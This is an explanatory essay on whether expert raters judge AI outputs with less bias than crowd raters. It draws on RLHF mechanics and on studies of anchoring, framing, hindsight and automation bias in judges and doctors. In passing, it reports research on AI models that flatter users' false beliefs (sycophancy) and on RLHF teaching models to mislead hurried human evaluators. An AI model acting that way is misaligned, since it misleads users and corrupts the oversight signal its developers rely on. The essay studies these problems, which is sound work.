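# Are expert overseers less biased than crowd raters when judging AI outputs?

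## What it means for a rater of AI outputs to be biased

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay people to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads an output, or two outputs side by side, and gives a score or picks the better one. Developers use these ratings to test and train the system, so mistakes in the ratings can affect how it behaves. Expert raters have professional training or long practice in the field of the output, such as doctors who judge medical advice. Lay raters lack that training. Many lay raters are crowd raters, whom developers and researchers hire online through platforms such as Prolific.

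Human judgment is expensive, and expert judgment is more so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method, puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars. For *ProMedical* (2026), a project on training medical chatbots, ten licensed physicians needed about half an hour per comparison. One reason to pay for that time is that doctors know more medicine than crowd raters. Another is that their training might make them less easily swayed by things that should not matter, such as a confident tone. These are separate claims, but evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

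Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, and a rater has to pick the better of its two answers. Patients take this drug once a week, and the same dose taken daily can kill. One answer is polished, warm and confidently worded but gives a daily dose, while the other is clumsy and full of hedges but gives the correct weekly dose.

### How a rating becomes part of a model

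The rater's pick becomes a preference label, a record of which of two outputs the rater thought was better. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, a second AI model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. The number is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

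The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r$ is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If 70 of 100 raters pick the polished answer, the best-fitting reward model gives it a reward 0.85 higher than the clumsy one, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. The calculation uses no facts about methotrexate. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data is only the better of the answers shown, and both may be wrong. Even when raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers have often reduced it to a win or loss before training. The preference of a doctor who knows that the daily dose could kill then counts the same as that of a lay rater who slightly liked the friendlier tone.

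Whether an error survives this process depends on how many raters share it. Suppose 30 of the 100 raters click at random and the other 70 all pick the weekly dose. The random clicks split about evenly, so the weekly dose wins by roughly 85 to 15 and the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. Random clicking is noise, which is error that differs from rater to rater and shrinks in the average. Now suppose that all the raters read carefully, but most prefer the daily dose because of its confident tone. Adding ten thousand similar raters will only increase the reward model's confidence that the daily dose is better. This is shared error. It is common to the members of a panel, meaning the raters whose scores for one output developers combine, so averaging does not remove it.

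Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a small bias among raters affects the chatbot trained on their labels. They focus on bias caused by stress, which is so far a hypothesis, and their figures are illustrative, but the algebra holds for any bias in one direction. If a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points too likely to pick a certain style, the overall preference for that style rises by 3 points, however many labels are collected. For two answers of equal merit, the share of labels favouring the answer in that style rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and the gap between the answers' rewards rises from zero to about 0.12. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured style by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.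 With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Real reward models show leanings of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions in which the user voices a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates increased agreement with the false belief on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

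No raters took part in that experiment, so the researchers rely on their theory and on earlier studies of preference data to attribute the tilt to humans. They suggest two mechanisms. A rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake the agreeing answer for the correct one, which a doctor is unlikely to do with methotrexate. But a rater may also know that the user is wrong and still prefer the answer that feels more supportive, and it is much less clear that a medical degree helps with that.

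Training can also exaggerate raters' tendencies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, and traces such tendencies to subtle patterns in the preference data.

### Knowledge, bias, noise and standards

Experts and lay raters can give different ratings for four reasons, and only one of them is bias.

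The most obvious difference between expert and crowd raters is knowledge. A doctor sees that the daily dose in an AI's answer is wrong, and a lay rater misses it. Bias is a different kind of error, one that pushes judgments in a predictable direction because of something that should not matter. A rater who would reject the wrong dose in hesitant prose but accept it in confident prose is biased towards confident prose, whatever their training.

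In practice, knowledge and bias are hard to separate, because ignorance can lead to bias. A lay rater who knew nothing about methotrexate and had no other leanings would pick the daily dose half the time. But people who don't know the answer may judge by how it reads, and then they will pick the polished one well over half the time. Ignorance can also produce shared error without any irrelevant cue, if most people assume that tablets are taken every day. Hiring doctors would fix both problems for methotrexate, but that wouldn't show that doctors are any better at resisting a confident tone on questions beyond their knowledge.

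Noise comes from slips and moods, as when a doctor rating the fortieth answer of the evening misses the word "daily". Researchers usually look for it by measuring inter-rater reliability, which is how far raters agree with one another beyond chance. High agreement rules out much of the noise, but raters who are all swayed by the same tone can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, but this compares them with labels from AI judges and leaves open how experts compare with lay raters.

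Raters can also differ in their standards. Suppose both answers give the weekly dose, and one adds that the patient should ring a pharmacist before starting. A doctor may value the caution and a lay rater may find it tiresome, but neither has made an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives a similar example: people want caution in safety-critical fields and dislike it in casual conversation. Pooling more raters does not settle such differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that many people's comparisons do not produce a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method combines their comparisons. Replacing lay raters with doctors would therefore change a chatbot even if neither group made mistakes.

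### Cue tests and side-by-side comparisons

The evidence on experts and lay raters comes mostly from two designs. The first is the cue test, in which the researcher writes two versions of the same material that differ only in something irrelevant, and assigns raters to the versions at random. For example, if both versions recommend the same daily dose but raters approve it more often when the tone is confident, tone caused the difference. The researcher can conclude this without knowing the right dose. Running the test on both doctors and lay raters shows how large the bias is in each group. But each test measures only the cue it varies, so a group that resists tone may still be swayed by length or by a number seen earlier.

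In a side-by-side comparison, both groups rate the same outputs and the researcher looks at where their ratings differ. This is closer to real rating work and can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't separate the four sources of difference.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used elements of both. They had chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, sometimes under a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowd raters, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers then marked 300 of the answers themselves and treated their own marks as the expert ones.

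| Hidden instruction | Answers that crowd raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more confident, the crowd raters marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more, which fits a crowd-rater bias towards confident prose. Checking whether the crowd raters agreed with each other would not have exposed it. In an earlier round of the same study, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers count as good.

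The design has weaknesses, though. The 300 answers were spread over five instructions (two of which varied the complexity of the language), or about 60 each, so the gap between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent is two or three answers. The instructions also changed more than tone. Chatbots told to sound unsure wrote shorter answers with fewer factual claims, and refused to answer 24 per cent of the time instead of 3.5 per cent; the researchers left the refusals out of the main analysis. A cleaner test would change only the tone of each answer. The study also cannot show whether experts resist a confident tone, because it used the experts' marks as the measure of truth.

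### Who decides what counts as an error

Side-by-side comparisons generally have this last weakness. If expert opinion is the standard, experts win by definition. In *ProMedical*, a senior physician settled any disagreement between the physicians, and the resulting consensus became the "gold standard". That is a sensible way to train a medical chatbot, but it would be worthless for comparing doctors with lay raters, because every lay rater who departed from the consensus would be counted as wrong and an error that all the doctors shared would go undetected. Common advice also assumes that the experts are right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers as a standard fault in preference data, and expert labels as one of the remedies.

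Rater bias can be measured against a standard of correctness that does not depend on the raters being studied. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the true quality of an output, the rating a person gives it in limited time, and the automatic reward that stands in for that rating during training. For programming problems, they measured true quality with automatic pass-or-fail tests, an average of 34 per problem. For reading questions, they used an answer key based on the judgments of three to five people working without a time limit, which is more reliable than a hurried rating but is still human opinion. Without these standards, they could not have found that training raised people's approval of the outputs but barely changed their correctness.

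For prose, researchers can plant the errors themselves. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes a test in which researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted, wrote nine major errors into them and sent them to more than 600 peer reviewers of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. It reports that the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors on average. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance of published randomized clinical trials* adds that nearly a quarter found one or none. Comparing the reviewers with their consensus could not have revealed this, because most of them missed most of the errors. Neither account mentions a lay group, so the result doesn't show whether experts overlook fewer errors than other people.

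The strongest design combines a planted error with a cue test. Doctors and lay raters would judge the methotrexate answer with the wrong, daily dose, with half of each group seeing it in confident prose and half in hesitant prose. The study would also include answers with the right dose, so that raters couldn't do well by rejecting everything. In a hypothetical result, doctors catch 80 per cent of the wrong doses in hesitant prose and 70 per cent in confident prose, while lay raters catch 25 and 15 per cent. The doctors are far better raters, but the two groups are equally biased in absolute terms, because confident prose lowers each group's catch rate by ten percentage points. In proportion, the lay raters are more biased, since they lose 40 per cent of their catches and the doctors lose 12.5 per cent, so a study has to declare its measure in advance. A side-by-side comparison would show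 only that the doctors did better.

### Why this matters for supervising stronger systems

The distinction matters more as AI systems become more capable than the people who rate them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge reliably unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, treats human error as a central obstacle to it. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes the problem of "systematic human error" as how to design a process that yields good outputs even though human judges, whose preferences become training signals, have limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

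The institute makes two assumptions in this statement. The first is that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. This excludes pure differences in standards and leaves only error. The second is that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, which weakens the usual case for experts. A doctor rating an answer that goes beyond current medical knowledge is in the same position as the lay rater with methotrexate, and what matters then is how much the doctor relies on tone, length or a first impression.

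UK AISI wants researchers to try remedies that include pooling several raters and giving more weight to confident ones. Pooling reduces noise. Weighting by confidence helps only if the more confident raters are more often right, and neither step removes a bias that all the raters share. UK AISI also notes that people can judge a human expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI systems offer similar signals. The crowd raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues seem to have relied on a signal of this kind, which misled them.

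In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat biased judgement and verification limited by expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision, with contested values as a third. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by much the same group, notes that psychologists have studied distortions of judgement for decades but have rarely applied that work to people evaluating open-ended text. Much of the controlled evidence on whether professional training protects against bias therefore comes from people, such as judges and doctors, who were not rating AI.

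## Judges in experiments on anchoring, framing and hindsight

Judges are an obvious group to test because much of their job is ignoring things that should not affect their decisions. They have to set aside inadmissible evidence and treat like cases alike, whoever the parties are. If training and practice protect people against bias in general, judges should be less biased than laypeople.

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five errors that psychologists had already documented in other people: anchoring, framing effects, hindsight bias, the inverse fallacy (a mistake about probability) and egocentric bias (the tendency to judge matters in one's own favour). Each had a significant effect on the judges' answers.

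### Numbers that should not affect an award

*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) reports an anchoring test in which judges read about an electrician hit by a delivery truck whose brakes had failed. He had spent months in hospital and could no longer use his legs. The researchers asked one group of judges only how much compensation they would award. Before answering the same question, the other group ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear a case of this type. The argument was hopeless, and all but two of the judges rejected it. Yet the 50 judges in this group awarded $882,000 on average, while the 66 who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000. The motion seems to have lowered awards by 29 per cent.

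This is a clean cue test, since the right award can't depend on whether the company filed a bad motion.

The same team later tested a high anchor, using the case of a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a crash. All the judges learned that settlement talks had failed, and some also learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in those talks. The average award was $808,000 among judges who weren't told of the demand and $2,210,000 among those who were. A few huge awards account for part of that difference, since the median rose only from $700,000 to $1 million, but the 25th percentile also rose, from $325,000 to $575,000. A judge might learn something from a $10 million demand about how badly the plaintiff was hurt, so this result should count for a little less than the first, though judges are still supposed to disregard what the parties say in settlement talks.

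Anchors also influence lay people. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes a study in which mock jurors awarded slightly more than $90,000 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000, and nearly $300,000 in the same case when the lawyer asked for $500,000. The judges' experiments used different cases and anchors, so these figures can't show whether anchors influence judges or lay people more.

Anchors can also be much less obvious than a lawyer's demand. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, ran studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation when they knew the law capped it. A plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a courtroom television show influenced their decisions, as did the order in which they sentenced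 two criminals.

Rachlinski and colleagues conclude from this that judges construct an award on the spot from whatever is in front of them, rather than estimating a correct award with some error, as is usually assumed. On their account, worse injuries still generally get more money, but the overall level of awards is partly arbitrary. If they are right, developers who ask raters for scores out of ten should worry more than those who ask which of two answers is better, because a rater who only compares never has to produce a number. The order in which a rater sees the answers could affect both kinds of judgment.

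### Knowing how things turned out

The hindsight problem concerned a prisoner who had sued over his medical treatment. The trial court dismissed the claim and penalised him for bringing it, and he appealed. The researchers told each judge one of three outcomes of the appeal: the higher court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it, or ordered a lesser one. They then asked which outcome had been most likely, given the facts of the case.

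| What the researchers told the judges | Picked "lesser penalty" | Picked "affirmed" | Picked "vacated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court ordered a lesser penalty (57 judges) | 38.6% | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| The court affirmed the penalty (54 judges) | 7.4% | 81.5% | 11.1% |
| The court vacated the penalty (54 judges) | 20.4% | 27.8% | 51.9% |

For each result, the group that had heard it reported was the most likely to call it predictable. The shares that picked the result they had heard were 38.6, 81.5 and 51.9 per cent, which add up to 172. If hearing a result had made no difference, the three groups would have answered alike and these shares would have added up to about 100.

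Some of this shift may be reasonable. A judge who is unsure how appeal courts treat such penalties learns something from hearing how one ruled. The question was also a little ambiguous, because judges were asked what was "most likely to have occurred" just after being told what had occurred. I would therefore treat 172 as an upper bound on the bias.

### Gains, losses and a falling barrel

Framing matters in court because the same settlement is a gain to one side and a loss to the other. Suppose a claim for $100,000 has an even chance of success and the parties could settle for $50,000. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but to gamble rather than accept a sure loss, so the plaintiff will tend to favor settling and the defendant will tend to favor going to trial. A neutral judge has no reason to see the offer as better for one side than the other.

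The frame affected the judges in the 2001 study, though apparently less than it affects lay people. It is unclear how much that result proves. In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) wrote that no one had yet clearly shown that judges *decide cases* differently when the facts present gains instead of losses. They then ran eight studies with over 1,000 judges, on disputes over matters such as salaries, medical malpractice and bankruptcy, and found all four kinds of framing effect they tested. In a later blog post, they describe a contract case in which a mistake cost the seller as much as it cost the buyer, but the judges treated the two differently. They add that lawyers are at least as vulnerable to framing as judges.

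The probability problem has a correct answer, which makes it easier to score. A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90 per cent of the time, and a safely secured one breaks loose 1 per cent of the time. How likely is it that negligence caused the accident? Most people seize on the 90 per cent. But that is the chance of a fall given negligence, and the question asks for the chance of negligence given a fall:

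$$P(\text{negligence} \mid \text{fall}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.3\%$$

Negligence is so rare in this warehouse that most of the barrels that fall were properly secured. The inverse fallacy is confusing the probability that a negligently secured barrel will fall with the probability that a fallen barrel was negligently secured. Psychologists link it to representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, and a falling barrel fits the picture of carelessness. The judges had to choose one of four ranges for the probability that negligence was involved. About 40 per cent correctly chose 0–25 per cent, and roughly as many chose 76–100 per cent.

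### Where the comparison with lay people came from

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie and colleagues found that all five illusions they tested affected judges, but that judges seemed somewhat less susceptible than lay people to framing and the inverse fallacy. All the participants were judges, so the comparison with lay people relies on figures from other studies and has weaker support.

For the barrel problem, Guthrie and colleagues (2007) compare judges with doctors rather than with lay people. In a 1978 study, fewer than 20 per cent of doctors solved a nearly identical medical problem. Judges may well be better at this than doctors, but the judges were choosing from four ranges, so blind guessing would have given a quarter of them the right answer. Doing better than another group of professionals also doesn't show that professional training helps.

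The evidence that anchors and known outcomes influence judges is much stronger than the evidence that judges are less biased than the public, because researchers randomly assigned judges to different versions of the material. Comparing judges' bias with the public's requires both groups to work on the same material.

### Judges beside jurors and law students

One such study predates *Inside the Judicial Mind*. Guthrie describes how Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave the same case to judges at a 1992 conference in Ohio and to jurors from an Ohio court. In the case, a man who was badly burned after pouring petrol on smouldering leaves blamed the maker of the petrol can. Some participants also learned that the maker had later sent customers a warning and recall letter, and that another judge had ruled the letter inadmissible.

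| | Found the maker liable without knowing of the letter | Found the maker liable after learning of the excluded letter |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0% | 25% |
| Jurors | 8.8% | 27.3% |

The letter raised findings of liability by 25 percentage points among judges and by 18.5 among jurors. Landsman and Rakos concluded that the two groups reacted similarly. The judges took a stricter view of the case from the start, perhaps because of their legal knowledge, but that knowledge did not help them disregard the letter.

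The recall letter has some bearing on whether the can was dangerous, but the law excludes such letters because companies would otherwise be afraid to fix their products. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich also tested evidence that was relevant but inadmissible. They let some judges hear a private recording of a plaintiff telling his lawyer that he had never asked for the film credit he was now suing over. Among judges who had not heard the tape, 25 of 45 ruled for the plaintiff, compared with 7 of the 24 who heard it and ruled it inadmissible. (The comparison leaves out twelve others who ruled that the tape should be disclosed, so the groups are no longer strictly random.) Somebody who only wanted to know what had happened would be right to use the tape. These judges broke a rule about what to consider, whereas judges influenced by a meaningless number are fooled by it. Raters of AI outputs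 can fail in both ways, and they risk the first kind of failure whenever their guidelines tell them to disregard something they have noticed.

Sympathy for a party is closer to being purely irrelevant, at least in law. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a war crimes appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

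Spamann and Klöhn independently varied the precedent that judges received and how sympathetic the defendant was. Half the judges received a real precedent holding that specific direction was necessary, which supported reversing the conviction, and half received one holding that it was not. Half read about a defendant who regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission after the war, and half about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences between the defendants had no bearing on the legal question. On average, the judges gave the precedent little weight and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. When Spamann and Klöhn later gave the experiment to students, the students were more likely to follow precedent and less likely to be swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran then ran it on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which applied the precedent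 and disregarded sympathy, much as the students had. Most of the other language models they tried gave similar results.

In this experiment the more experienced group was the more biased one, if bias is the right word. With 31 judges spread over four versions, each version had only about eight, which is enough to suggest a pattern but leaves its strength very uncertain. The judges may also have been applying a different standard. Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism and the judges' approach realism, meaning that judges depart from the rules when the rules lead to a result they think wrong. A judge who believes that remorse ought to count has not made a mistake by considering it, and Posner and Saran leave open whether the model's stricter reading of the law made it a better or worse judge.

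The result also doesn't show that less training means less bias. Law students have had some legal training, and it may be the kind that rewards sticking to the rules. People with no legal training do seem to show bias. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) note earlier experiments in which emotional reactions to the parties influenced mock jurors.

### Quick answers and misplaced confidence

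Guthrie and colleagues explain these results with their intuitive-override model, in which a judge first has a fast, effortless reaction to a case and may then correct it by slower reasoning. To see how often judges make the correction, the researchers used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles by the psychologist Shane Frederick. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The price that springs to mind for the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

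The researchers gave the test to Florida trial judges at a conference in 2006. The 252 judges who answered all three questions averaged 1.23 correct answers. In Frederick's studies, the average was 1.24 across all 3,428 participants, 1.18 for students at the University of Michigan and 1.43 for students at Harvard. Years on the bench made almost no difference to a judge's score, which the researchers find unsurprising because judges seldom learn whether their rulings were right.

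For anyone who combines the ratings of several experts, the pattern of wrong answers is more interesting than the average. On the bat-and-ball question, 181 judges were wrong, and 175 of them (69 per cent of all the judges) gave the same answer, ten cents. These highly educated professionals shared an error that any of them could have caught with a little arithmetic.

Judges who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong seem to have found it easier than those who got it right. Each judge estimated what share of the judges in the room would solve it, which gives a rough measure of how easy it seemed to them. The average estimate was 91 per cent among those who gave the wrong answer, ten cents, and 65 per cent among those who gave the right answer, five cents. The gap was smaller on the other two puzzles, and on the last it was not statistically significant. The UK AI Security Institute's suggestion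 of giving more weight to confident raters would have backfired badly on the first puzzle, because it would have favoured the judges who were wrong. The puzzle isn't a legal judgment, and the researchers treat the test as evidence about how judges think in general.

### Problems on which judges resisted

In one experiment, however, hindsight had no detectable effect on judges. They considered a case in which a police officer outside a concert smelled what he believed to be burnt methamphetamine coming from a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to grant a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that the officer had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day, and had to decide whether a court could admit this evidence. Both decisions depended on whether the officer had good enough grounds for a search before he opened the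 boot. Of the judges who didn't know what was inside, 23.9 per cent thought he did, compared with 27.7 per cent of those who knew. The difference was well within what chance could produce.

This is surprising because the discovery of a murder weapon should be about as hard to ignore as anything in these studies. Guthrie and colleagues suggest two reasons. Trial judges know the law on searches well, and its many complex rules may make them realize that a gut reaction is not enough. The judges also had to make a ruling in this experiment, whereas the problem about the prisoner's appeal required a prediction, for which a hunch may feel good enough.

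Guthrie mentions that an inadmissible confession did not affect judges' decisions either. Guthrie and colleagues cite a study of bankruptcy judges, who are specialists, in which anchoring and framing influenced the judges but some emotional factors did not. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) write in their review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, that judges sometimes resist common errors that influence ordinary adults.

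I think legal training can protect judges, but only narrowly. It seems to work best where the profession has a detailed procedure for the exact question and the judge follows it. Judges have no such procedure for setting a sum for pain and suffering, and anchors sway them easily there. If the same holds for doctors who rate chatbots, I would expect them to be harder to sway on whether a dose is correct than on how "helpful" an answer is on a scale of one to seven. None of these experiments tests that extrapolation.

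### Do questionnaires exaggerate the bias?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judges' responses to short written cases, often collected at conferences. In court, judges hear from lawyers on both sides, can take time to think, and know that a higher court may overturn their decisions. They might ignore an irrelevant anchor when their decision has real consequences.

Guthrie and colleagues accept that judges take more care in court than on a questionnaire, but they note that their participants worked in silence and seemed to take the task seriously, and that rewards for accuracy don't always improve people's judgment. They also doubt that the safeguards of a real court help as much as one might hope, because judges make many rulings on the spot during a trial, and appeals are uncommon and usually fail. By one count they cite, only about one in a hundred filings in the federal trial courts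 ended in a reversal.

The war crimes experiment addresses part of the objection by using better materials. The judges had the trial court's opinion, an agreed statement of facts, written arguments from both sides, the statute and a precedent, and sympathy still influenced them. However, they had no real defendant before them, and their decisions could not be appealed.

Rachlinski and Wistrich review many studies of real cases, where judges face pressures that are missing from experiments. Some immigration judges grant asylum in a high percentage of cases and others almost never do, so the outcome depends on which judge an applicant gets. In Chicago's county courts, where cases are assigned randomly, the gap between the sentences given to Black and to white defendants was much larger for some judges than for others. Federal judges with at least one daughter were 7 per cent more likely than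 judges without one to side with the woman bringing a case about gender, but no different in other cases. Lawyers, time and the threat of appeal did not remove these influences.

Field studies of judges mostly concern politics, race and gender, and provide little evidence about anchoring or hindsight. They are also harder to interpret than experiments, because real cases differ in many ways at once. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the same trade-off in research comparing judges with risk-prediction software: experiments simplify the information that real judges face, while observational studies are more realistic but make it hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that researchers probably dwell too much on judges' failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases bias distorts. The vignette experiments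 are therefore good evidence that irrelevant cues can influence judges, but they don't reliably measure the size of that influence in court.

I think the objection has less force for people who rate chatbot answers, because their working conditions are much more like a questionnaire at a conference than a trial. They typically work alone and quickly, hear no argument from an opposing side, and give scores that nobody will appeal.

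### Remedies proposed for courts

Guthrie and colleagues end with a list of reforms meant to make judges deliberate more, supported mostly by research on people other than judges. The simplest is to give judges more time, which would require more judges. Another is to have judges write out their reasons, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, people who had to give reasons got better at estimating the length of the Amazon but worse at predicting which advertisement others would prefer. In another, people who chose a poster by instinct were happier with it later than people who had to explain their choice. If these results carry over to rating AI outputs, asking for written reasons should help raters judge factual accuracy but might make them worse at judging which of two poems is better.

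Training in statistics improves people's reasoning, though even psychologists with mathematical training make intuitive mistakes about probability. The researchers also propose having experienced judges from elsewhere review a sample of each judge's decisions every two years, which would give judges some of the feedback they don't get from appeals.

Some evidence from medicine supports checklists. A computerised reminder system there cut the share of unsafe diagnostic work-ups from 45.2 to 32.7 per cent. Courts already use something similar when the law lists several factors that a judge must weigh, but judges sometimes rely on one or two and ignore the rest.

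To counter framing, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges "imagine the opposite" by asking whether they would decide the same way if the parties' positions were reversed. This only works for judges who have noticed the frame, and Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect that framing will still influence cases.

The proposal Guthrie and colleagues consider most promising is to divide the work between two judges. One would run the settlement talks, and the other, who never hears of the $10 million demand, would set the damages. This doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bias. It is expensive in court, since it can mean two judges for one case, but it may cost almost nothing in a rating project, because the developer controls what appears on the rater's screen and can leave out earlier scores and other people's verdicts. The developer can't remove a cue that is part of the answer itself, such as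 a confident tone.

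## Doctors, framing effects and wrong suggestions from AI

Doctors' work resembles rating AI outputs more closely than judges' work does, because many doctors now have to decide whether to accept an AI system's suggestion. Studies of doctors also offer more direct comparisons than studies of judges, because researchers have given the same problems to doctors and lay people, or to senior and junior doctors.

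### Framing in doctors, students and patients

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gives better long-term survival, while radiation gives better short-term survival, as Mazur and Hickam (1990) describe in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*.

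Some people read the probability of surviving each treatment, and others read the probability of dying. These are the same facts, since a 90 per cent chance of surviving an operation is a 10 per cent chance of dying from it. Yet physicians, students and patients all found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures described survival. Medical training did not remove this framing effect, though it may have made it smaller, since the groups could have shifted in the same direction by different amounts.

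Surgery also gained support when the researchers named the two treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the probability of being alive at various times. Neither shift is clearly a bias, because a doctor told that a treatment is surgery can draw on what she knows about it, and life expectancy is different information from the chance of surviving the first month.

People usually gamble more when they face losses, but in the lung cancer problem, describing outcomes in terms of death made them less likely to choose surgery, the option with the greater immediate risk. A developer who relied on the usual pattern to correct for framing would have corrected for the wrong bias.

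The effect of wording on doctors' choices can depend on the patient. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a study from Purdue University, physicians answered a treatment problem based on one that earlier researchers had given to students, and made choices similar to the students'. The wording influenced the physicians when the patients had haemophilia but not when the patients were intravenous drug users. A researcher who tested only one of these versions could conclude that doctors are prone to framing or that they are immune to it, depending on the version.

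Training in statistics may help. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* covers students and residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) in Argentina. Several framing effects shrank after the training, though some only modestly. Attribute framing, in which people judge something more favourably when it is described by its rate of good outcomes rather than bad ones, was among the most persistent. The participants answered the same questionnaire before and after the training, so familiarity with the questions may explain part of the improvement.

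Doctors' mistakes can also come from gaps in knowledge, not only from bias. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites retrospective research in which biases contributed to about three-quarters of diagnostic errors. That figure is probably too high, because reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong can easily find a bias to blame, which is itself a form of hindsight bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to a similar degree. So when senior doctors do better than juniors, part of the reason may be that they know more medicine.

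### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. People who supervise AI are especially at risk because they usually see the machine's answer before working out their own.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and classified them using BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps, such as a routine check-up or a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the system was simulated and the researchers controlled its suggestions. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

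| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. Experience mattered most when the suggested category was too high. The researchers measured how far such suggestions shifted radiologists' ratings, and the averages were 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

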